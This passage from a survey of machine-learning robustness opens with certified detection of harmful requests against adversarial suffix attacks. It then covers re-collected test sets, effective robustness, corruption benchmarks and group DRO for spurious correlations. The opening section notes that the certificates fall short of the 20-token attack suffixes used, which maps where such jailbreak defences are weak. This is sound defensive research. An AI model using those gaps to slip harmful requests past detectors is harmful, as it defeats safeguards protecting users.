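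They used a million altered copies of each of 50 harmful requests, with 99% confidence for each request. The table shows the average number of changes the certificates cover. The last column uses random characters, as SmoothLLM does, and counts characters instead of tokens.

| Model used as detector | Random tokens | Masked tokens | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
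| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Estimated limit from meaning | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

For the last row, Chen and colleagues read each request and estimated how many changes it could take before it might lose its harmful meaning. On these short requests, the best certificates come close to that limit, so a better proof could add little without forcing the detector to flag harmless text. Longer prompts leave more room for improvement. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, while the best certificate for Llama-3-8B covered 6.84.

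They also considered suffixes separately, leaving the first ten tokens of each prompt unaltered and randomising the rest more heavily. For Llama-3-8B, the certificates covered an average of 6.57 changed tokens with masking and 5.26 changed characters with the kind of noise SmoothLLM uses. The attacks in their experiments used 20-token suffixes.

Even these small guarantees depend on the extremely low threshold. Raising it to 0.1 reduced the average guarantee to zero for both kinds of token noise in the configurations that Chen and colleagues checked, and they have no independent estimate of how often the original threshold would flag harmless prompts. The original threshold would also require a lot of computation. If the detector answers only yes or no, 46 alarms in a million copies are enough to reject a prompt, and a defender would need to test tens of thousands of copies of each message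 to distinguish that rate from zero.

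## Re-collected test sets and corruption benchmarks

The attacks and certificates described so far concern altered copies of existing test inputs. Measuring natural shift requires unaltered inputs, and one way to get them is to build a well-known test set a second time. A group at Berkeley that included Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt did this for images and then, with much the same method, for text. Benchmarks that add noise did not move from images to text in the same way, because language researchers were testing noisy text before the best-known image benchmark appeared.

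### New pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years. Models chosen because they score best on those pictures may do worse on new ones. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected a new CIFAR-10 test set and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. The following year, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to more models and to ImageNet.

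The new pictures came from the original sources, a large collection of tiny images for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet. Two graduate students labelled the new CIFAR-10 pictures, a job done by paid labellers for the original. For ImageNet, crowdworkers followed instructions closely matched to the original ones. The new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures, and the CIFAR-10 one has 2,000.

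Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate L into three parts. Let S be the original test set, D the distribution it came from, and S′ and D′ the new ones:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The difference in accuracy between the original test set, S, and the re-collected one has three parts. The adaptivity gap arises when researchers have chosen models to suit S. The distribution gap comes from differences in how the two sets were built. The third part is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point in either direction for a set of 10,000 images.

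A large adaptivity gap would mean that some of the decade's progress was limited to the test images, whereas a large distribution gap would mean that the progress was real but the models were sensitive to details of how the data was collected.

One model's drop cannot distinguish the two, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Researchers had developed the later, more accurate ones after more rounds of testing on the same pictures, so overfitting should have cost those models more. In fact they lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method without a deep network fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Straight lines described the results well:

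CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point of accuracy gained on the original images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. This is strong evidence against overfitting that grows over time, but overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount would not change the slope between the two scores.

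The remaining explanation was the distribution gap. Crowdworkers had selected the pictures that belonged to a given class, and a picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. Pictures in the original ImageNet test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Recht and colleagues built three new versions of the test set from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates.

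| Pictures chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| With a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| With the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The first of the three versions is usually called ImageNetV2. Accuracy varied by 14 points depending on the version, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed after AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the field's rapid progress.

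Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. ImageNet's builders had already discarded most of the confusing pictures, but the Flickr pool still contained many. If eight of ten workers select a Flickr photograph, it is more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same score to be a confusing picture that scored high by chance. Matching on the noisy scores therefore produces a harder test set.

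A simplified model of the process has n workers per picture and two parameters, α and β, that describe the unfiltered pool. In this model, a share n / (n + α + β) of the new set follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the values Engstrom and colleagues use to illustrate the distributions, 29% of the new set would follow the pool.

For "Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication", 40 workers judged each picture again. The average selection frequency, the share of workers who said a picture matched its label, was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the first measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias caused by noise in those first measurements, the paper estimates that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remain unexplained. Most of the drop therefore occurs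 because ImageNetV2's pictures are harder.

### Four new test sets for SQuAD

Recht and colleagues had suggested repeating the experiment in language processing. Miller, Krauth and colleagues did so in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), using SQuAD, the reading-comprehension benchmark to which Jia and Liang had added distractor sentences. Miller's group kept the three-part formula but improved the design by building four test sets.

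The first test set uses new paragraphs from SQuAD's list of Wikipedia articles, in versions from about the time SQuAD appeared. A drop in scores on this set would point to overfitting or a difference in procedure. The other three sets use New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and answers for all four sets under nearly the original instructions, so any additional drop on the last three comes from the change of text.

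Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new sets, and some of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set. The table combines their results with those for images. Scores are accuracy for images and F1 for text. The slope is the number of points gained on the new test for each point gained on the original.

| Original test | New test | Drop for models | Drop for people | Slope |
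|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | same source | 3 to 15 | not significant | 1.69 |
| ImageNet | same source | 11 to 14 | small | 1.11 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 1.5 on average | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| SQuAD | New York Times | 3.8 on average | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| SQuAD | Reddit | 14.0 on average | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| SQuAD | Amazon | 17.4 on average | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The Wikipedia slope is slightly below 1. XLNet, the best model, lost 2.7 points there, while BiDAF, an older model, lost 0.7. The new questions are probably a little harder for anyone who does very well, since people also lost 2.7 points. Mild overfitting would produce the same pattern among the models, but it wouldn't explain the human drop, because nobody had selected the people for their scores on the old test.

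People scored only 0.3 points lower on Amazon reviews than on new Wikipedia paragraphs, but the models scored about 16 points lower. Miller and colleagues tested whether the types of answer, the grammar of the questions or the reasoning needed could explain the models' drop, and each accounted for at most a small part of it. This result is easier to interpret than the one for ImageNetV2, because the new Wikipedia set and the human scores limit how much of the drop could come from how the researchers built the tests.

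### Effective robustness

On most of these test sets, models that score higher on the original test also lose fewer points on the new one. A training method can therefore appear to make a model robust merely by raising its ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that removes this effect. They fit a line to models trained in the standard way and use it to predict β(a), the accuracy under shift of a model with original accuracy a. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it exceeds that prediction:

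ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test and acc₂ is accuracy under shift. In this invented example, a standard model with 80% original accuracy gets 68% under shift, and each further point of original accuracy adds 1.1 points.

| Invented model | Original test | Under shift | Predicted under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 71% | 68% | +3 |
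| B | 90% | 79% | 79% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 62% | 57% | +5 |

Model B is the most accurate under shift but is no more robust than its accuracy on the original test predicts. Model C has the highest effective robustness but the lowest accuracy on both tests. If somebody had made C by applying a defence to a model that scored 80% on the original test and 68% under shift, the defence would have reduced accuracy under shift by 6 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and they count a defence as useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

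Taori et al. (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. A line predicting ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy fitted the standard models almost perfectly, and few models scored above it (a gain called effective robustness). Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise, and hardly at all (−0.05) with effective robustness to PGD attacks. The warning that robustness to synthetic shift need not carry over to natural shift is based on these figures.

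Results varied more on other test sets. On pairs of nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was negative. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Training on far more data was the only approach that helped on several kinds of shift, but it did not always help. Two networks trained with the same 300 million Google images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

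Engstrom and colleagues' correction undermines this measure less than it does the original 11.7-point drop. If ImageNetV2 is harder, it is harder for every model, and the line already accounts for the difference.

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple account of how such a line could arise. Give each picture a difficulty, and suppose that difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Give each model a skill s. If the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty through Φ, the normal distribution's cumulative function, the model's accuracy is

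accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse function from the randomized smoothing formula, to the accuracy on each test set gives a linear function of s. On that scale, accuracy on one test set is therefore a linear function of accuracy on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ is 1 on both test sets and the mean difficulty rises by 0.5. A model with 90% accuracy falls to 82%, while one with 70% falls to 57%. The weaker model loses more accuracy even though the shift in difficulty is the same for both. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

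### How far the line holds in text

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested the linear pattern on more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was at least 0.98 for most of its image tests, including satellite photographs taken in later years. The pattern failed for some artificial corruptions, notably Gaussian noise, and for tumour detection in tissue slides from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new one.

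All of that evidence is about images, but the SQuAD models' scores on text also lay close to a line, with an R² of 0.99 on new Wikipedia passages, 0.97 on the New York Times, 0.90 on Reddit and 0.89 on Amazon. Rescaling the scores with Φ⁻¹ raised the Amazon figure to 0.94, as it had improved the fits for images.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to over 350 models and 15 other question-answering datasets. Models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the usual way followed the same trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift, regardless of architecture, and model size was not strongly related to effective robustness. Models trained with FreeLB, which perturbs word embeddings during training, stayed on that trend, so their accuracy under shift improved only as much as their gains in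 ordinary accuracy predicted.

Models with little or no training on SQuAD were well above the trend. Some received only the passage and the question (zero-shot), and others also received a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning). The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context one by more than 10 points on SQuAD but did about equally well on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. Image researchers had found the same with zero-shot classifiers.

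Part of that advantage comes from the definition. A fine-tuned model has been trained on SQuAD, but a zero-shot model has no reason to do better on SQuAD than elsewhere. The zero-shot model can be above the line because it lacks the boost on SQuAD that fine-tuning gives, even if it is no better on unfamiliar text.

Some of the 15 datasets also depart from the average trend. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with web search results, gains on SQuAD led to unusually small improvements, and most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved faster once they passed an F1 score of about 70 on SQuAD, so the trend is two lines with different slopes.

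The linear relation therefore also holds in question answering, though less tightly than in images and with more exceptions. There is less evidence from other language tasks. Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote all of these studies of the relation except Engstrom and colleagues' criticism, so the agreement between images and text comes largely from one circle of researchers using a common method.

### Graded noise in pictures and sentences

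The second benchmark design corrupts existing inputs according to fixed rules. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, to ImageNet's standard test images. Each kind has five levels of severity, for 75 versions in all. The benchmark's rules forbid training on these corruptions, because a network trained on foggy images may learn to handle fog without becoming more robust in general. Later users often add four more corruptions, for a total of 19.

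An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warned that results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict results on larger ones. Caution is therefore warranted with CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same test to CIFAR-10, whose images are that size.

Belinkov and Bisk published *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) eight months before the first version of ImageNet-C appeared. They compared artificial misspellings with natural ones and found that robustness to one kind of noise gave only limited robustness to the other. Taori and colleagues cite this main result as a close parallel to their own.

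*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported more hopeful results from training on a mixture of artificial errors. Natural misspellings lower a system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, and the training recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of that loss. With the heaviest natural noise, the German score rose from 12.49 to 23.34. On clean text, scores changed by less than one point. But the training made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate test of noisy text, so the benefit may be limited to noise that resembles the training errors.

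These translation experiments graded noise by percentage, the obvious text equivalent of the severity levels used for images, but percentage is a poorer scale. Making an image corruption more severe, for example by adding more noise, makes the whole picture a little worse. A typo rate measures how common errors are, but not where they fall. If one word in ten has a typo, a 239-word film review still contains more than 200 intact words, while a ten-word sentence may lose the only word that matters. Changing one letter turns "this is not good" into "this is now good", which reverses the right answer, while misspelling "the" has no effect on it. A percentage also can't measure how much text differs between sources, such as Wikipedia and Amazon reviews.

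Severity levels for images have a milder version of these problems. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP and found that Gaussian noise noticeably lowered its accuracy from level 3, while the related shot noise did so only from level 4. The levels therefore rank images within one kind of corruption, but two kinds at the same level may not be equally hard. *SwordBench* also leaves out level 5, because that much damage often hides the object. When the object is hidden, a person can't give the original answer either. Text attacks have the same validity problem with much smaller changes.

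### Pretrained transformers and harder text shifts

Hendrycks also tested language models, in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), using seven text datasets with realistic shifts instead of graded noise. Pretrained transformers such as BERT lost much less accuracy than older designs, including LSTMs and models that ignore word order. Larger transformers were not always more robust, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, could reduce robustness. More varied pre-training data could improve it, which fits what Taori and colleagues found for images.

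A smaller drop does not by itself show effective robustness, however, because more accurate models usually lose fewer points. A comparison of drops would have to control for accuracy. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) also compared ten models on partly noisy data and found that the pretrained transformers were less robust than older models. This finding is compatible with the smaller drop if pre-training helps more with unfamiliar subjects and styles than with noise.

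Models may also have done well because the shifts were too easy. Some shifts were clearly mild. BERT lost only about 2 F1 points when SQuAD's text changed from Wikipedia to the New York Times, compared with almost 12 on Amazon reviews. Two later benchmarks assembled broader collections of datasets. *GLUE-X* (2022) trains models on eight datasets from GLUE and tests them on 16 datasets. BOSS (Yuan et al., 2023) covers five tasks, each with one large training dataset, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment, and three shifted ones. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes BOSS as an effort to make such tests more challenging.

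According to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), the results from BOSS still show a positive correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. This is a weaker claim than a linear relationship, since a positive correlation allows considerable scatter and several different slopes.

However, a bigger drop in performance does not necessarily mean a bigger change in language. Benchmarks such as BOSS and GLUE-X combine existing datasets, whose makers used different instructions, annotators and kinds of question. Miller and colleagues avoided that method for this reason, noting that even people's F1 scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a question-answering set based on news articles. The selection of examples can also add difficulty. The 2025 survey lists DynaSent, a sentiment dataset whose makers looked for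 sentences that existing models would get wrong. Much of this difficulty can be specific to the model used for selection, which is why later models improved very quickly on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. BOSS and GLUE-X make it harder to claim that text models are robust based on one mild shift, but they separate the causes of failure less well than the four SQuAD sets do.

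### Current models

Image researchers still use ImageNet-C much as it was designed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested models at all five severity levels on random samples of 100,000 corrupted images. OODRobustBench, a 2024 benchmark covered in the same survey as BOSS, measures how well robustness to adversarial attacks holds up when the dataset changes. Robustness falls considerably, but robust accuracy on the original data linearly predicts robust accuracy on the new data.

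Language models still make more mistakes when a prompt contains typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested the open model families Gemma, Qwen and OLMo with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. Qwen's accuracy on natural language inference hardly changed at 10%, and OLMo lost less than 10 points even at 70%. On mathematical word problems, however, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest rate. Larger models started from higher scores but also lost accuracy. The same typo rate evidently harms some tasks more than others, perhaps because one misread number can make a calculation wrong.

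*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) altered the inputs to several tasks in different ways:

| Task | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about prices | different currency format | 96% | 91% |
| Questions about prices | typos | 96% | 80% |
| MMLU, exam questions | different symbols for the options | 65% | 60% |
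| MMLU, exam questions | added distractor | 65% | 55% |

The distractor lowered scores by 10 points, a much smaller drop than Jia and Liang's sentences caused in 2017, but the tasks and distractors differ too much to compare the two directly. The strongest systems of 2026 may also do better than these models. Effective robustness would be hard to calculate for any of them because it requires several models with the same original distribution. Developers now train language models on different and largely undisclosed mixtures of web text.

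## Worst-group training tested on both images and text

Average accuracy on a test set can hide failure on a small part of it. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 98% of birds photographed in their usual surroundings, which make up 95% of the pictures, and 40% of the others. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 40%.

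Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to do better on the group where it performs worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on two image datasets and a text dataset. Language researchers therefore did not have to adapt it from images, as they did with adversarial training and randomized smoothing.

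### Water backgrounds and negation words

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds for most of the training data but not in general. Wang and colleagues note that language researchers have also called it dataset bias, annotation artefacts or group shift.

For images, Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so a model can do well while ignoring the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

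The text data came from MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which negation words are an accidental clue to the label "contradiction". In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that the label is "contradiction" for 76% of pairs whose second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", compared with 30% of other pairs. A model that relies on those words will fail on "The room was empty" and "There was nobody in the room", where the second sentence follows from the first. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have a second sentence that contains one of those words and follows from the first.

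Each combination of label and feature forms a group, so Waterbirds has four groups and MultiNLI has six. Guessing the type of bird from the background alone would be right for 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures. Guessing a MultiNLI label from the presence of a negation word would be right for only 38% of pairs, hardly better than the 33% from always giving the same answer. Negation is also part of a sentence's meaning, whereas the background doesn't change the type of bird. Deleting "nobody" can change the correct label, so a good model has to use the word without predicting the label from it alone.

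### A precursor in language modelling

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) published a precursor for text, *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, two months before the group DRO paper, and three of its four authors worked on both. They studied models that predict text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A model trained on Yelp reviews reached 32 on other Yelp reviews. When reviews made up 10% of the training text and news the other 90%, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

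Oren and colleagues used a clustering program to sort sentences into topics, and minimised the loss on the worst mixture of topics. They used topics rather than individual sentences because the hardest sentences include ungrammatical ones, to which a model should assign low probability. They limited each topic's share of the mixture to 1/α times its share of the training text. With α = 0.2, a topic that made up 10% of the training text could make up at most half of the mixture.

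Some topics are also harder to predict than others, however good the model. If the training compared raw losses, it would concentrate on long news stories even where no improvement was possible. Oren and colleagues corrected for this by taking each topic's loss and subtracting the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. Their method, topic CVaR, lowered perplexity on Yelp reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase that the news had caused. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training text.

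### The group DRO objective

Sagawa and colleagues replaced the automatically found topics with groups that a researcher defines in advance. Hu and colleagues had used the same idea in 2018 for changes in the proportions of labels. The goal is

min over θ of max over g of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~P_g [ L(θ, x, y) ]

where P_g is the distribution of examples in group g. The loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore also does well if the proportions of the groups change.

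Group DRO and adversarial training have the same min-max form, but group DRO takes the inner maximum over groups of examples, while adversarial training takes it over changes to a single input. Text researchers therefore had to replace the norm ball in adversarial training, but the group DRO formula is the same for images and text. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but not at test time.

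Training keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. After measuring the group losses L_g, the algorithm updates the weights:

q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σ q_h exp(ηL_h), summing over all groups h

Here η is a step size. The algorithm then updates the model, multiplying the gradient from each example by its group's weight. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would reach 0.13 and 0.87. Topic CVaR had given the worst topics as much weight as its limit allowed at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found that kind of update unstable under some settings. Group DRO's running time is within 5% of ordinary training's.

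### Why group DRO needed strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, compared with 24% of the women. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Average, ordinary | Worst group, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, group DRO |
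|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
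| MultiNLI | early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. A large network can memorise its training set, including the 56 waterbirds on land, without learning what a waterbird looks like. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so even the largest loss leaves group DRO almost nothing to reduce.

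Regularisation stops the network from fitting every example, so it must give up accuracy on some groups to gain it on others. On Waterbirds, with a penalty on large parameters 10,000 times the usual one, a network trained the ordinary way classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly even in the training data, while one trained with group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. The penalty on CelebA was 1,000 times the usual one.

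Early stopping helped BERT, but larger penalties did not. Stopping early suited language researchers, who normally fine-tune for only a few passes through the data, whereas image researchers often train until the network fits every training image.

Even a regularised model can overfit its small groups. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss during training, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant they tuned. For groups of 56 and 3,498 pictures, the additions are 0.134C and 0.017C, so the algorithm gives the smaller group more weight than it would based on training loss alone. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

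A simpler alternative to group DRO is to draw examples from every group equally often. After a wider search for good settings, this came within 3.4 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

### Known groups and unseen sources

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested group DRO on ten datasets with shifts from real applications. It compared group DRO with ordinary training and with two methods designed for data from unfamiliar sources, CORAL and IRM. CORAL penalises a model when its internal features have different means and covariances in different groups. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between groups. These are the results for six of the datasets. The measures differ between rows, so only scores within a row are comparable.

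| Data | What changes at test time | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | proportions of known groups | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Amazon reviews | new users | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Computer code | new projects | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Wildlife photographs | new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour slides | new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
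| Satellite pictures | later years, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

Group DRO beat ordinary training only on CivilComments, a toxic-language detection dataset whose groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions. Even there, its worst-group accuracy of 70.0% was far below the 92.2% that ordinary training averaged over all comments. Koh and colleagues say CORAL and IRM also gained on this dataset because the version of training used for them showed the model more comments from minority groups. The only other gain across all ten datasets was CORAL's 1.8 points on wildlife photographs.

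Group DRO also failed to help with reviews and code, so the results divide by the kind of shift rather than between images and text. On tumour slides, it treats each training hospital as a group, and doing well at the worst of those hospitals may not help at a new one. CivilComments was the only dataset where only the proportions of known groups changed. WILDS therefore can't show whether group DRO would help with images under the same kind of shift, although Waterbirds and CelebA suggest that it would.

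### Balancing the groups instead

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether equal group sizes would work as well as group DRO. One of their methods draws more often from small groups, like the baseline in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Another discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 training pictures. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and reported worst-group accuracy:

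| Dataset | Ordinary | Resampled groups | Discarded examples | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

Balancing the data matched group DRO within the margin of error on every dataset except MultiNLI. Discarding examples also made training about seven times faster. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce worst-group error for a linear classifier when extreme values are common in the data.

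Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing fails on MultiNLI because negation words help with only a small share of the examples, so removing the correlation brings a small benefit that the loss of training data cancels out. This fits the results. Discarding examples to balance the groups leaves less than 5% of the data on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, but MultiNLI is the only one where it doesn't help much. However, MultiNLI is also a harder task, so a model may need more examples to learn it, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

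The ordinary models also did much better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' tests. Compared with those tests' results after the wider search for settings, group DRO's lead over ordinary training fell from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA, but only from 11.3 to 10.4 on the text dataset MultiNLI. Much of group DRO's apparent advantage on images therefore depended on how well the researchers had tuned ordinary training.

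Ordinary training still benefited from group labels in this comparison, because Idrissi and colleagues used them to choose the settings and stopping point. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

### SubpopBench

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on SubpopBench, their benchmark of 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. One of the strongest methods was deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer on balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracy with and without group labels. Without group labels, the methods can only balance or weight the classes.

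| Dataset | Ordinary, labels | Group DRO, labels | DFR, labels | Ordinary, no labels | Group DRO, no labels | DFR, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 57.6% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 70.6% | 69.6% | 63.2% | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 76.0% | 68.5% | 66.4% | 64.1% | 63.8% |

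With group labels, DFR did best on both image datasets, but group DRO led all 20 methods on MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the models, so the figures with labels are best cases. Group DRO's 9.2-point gain on MultiNLI is again close to the gains in the two earlier studies, while its gains on Waterbirds and CelebA fall between those in the earlier studies.

Without group labels, both methods still helped on images but did little or nothing for text. The best of all the methods on MultiNLI gained only 0.4 points over ordinary training. On CivilComments, the best gain was 5.4 points, from mildly reweighting the classes.

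Yang and colleagues concluded that current methods help with spurious correlations and unequal class sizes, but barely with attribute imbalance, where one feature is much rarer than another. They classify Waterbirds and CelebA as spurious correlation, and MultiNLI and CivilComments as attribute imbalance. None of their text datasets falls under spurious correlation, so the benchmark cannot fully separate the effect of the type of shift from the effect of the type of input. On one of their measures, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the link between feature and label is 0.87 in Waterbirds, 0.31 in CelebA, 0.25 in MultiNLI and 0.19 in CivilComments. CelebA is therefore closer to the text datasets than to Waterbirds, so the strength of the link alone probably doesn't explain the different results.

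They also found a simple way to choose a model without group labels, which is to pick the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Models chosen this way had worst-group accuracy an average of 2.4 points below the best possible choice, compared with 10.2 points for models chosen by overall accuracy.

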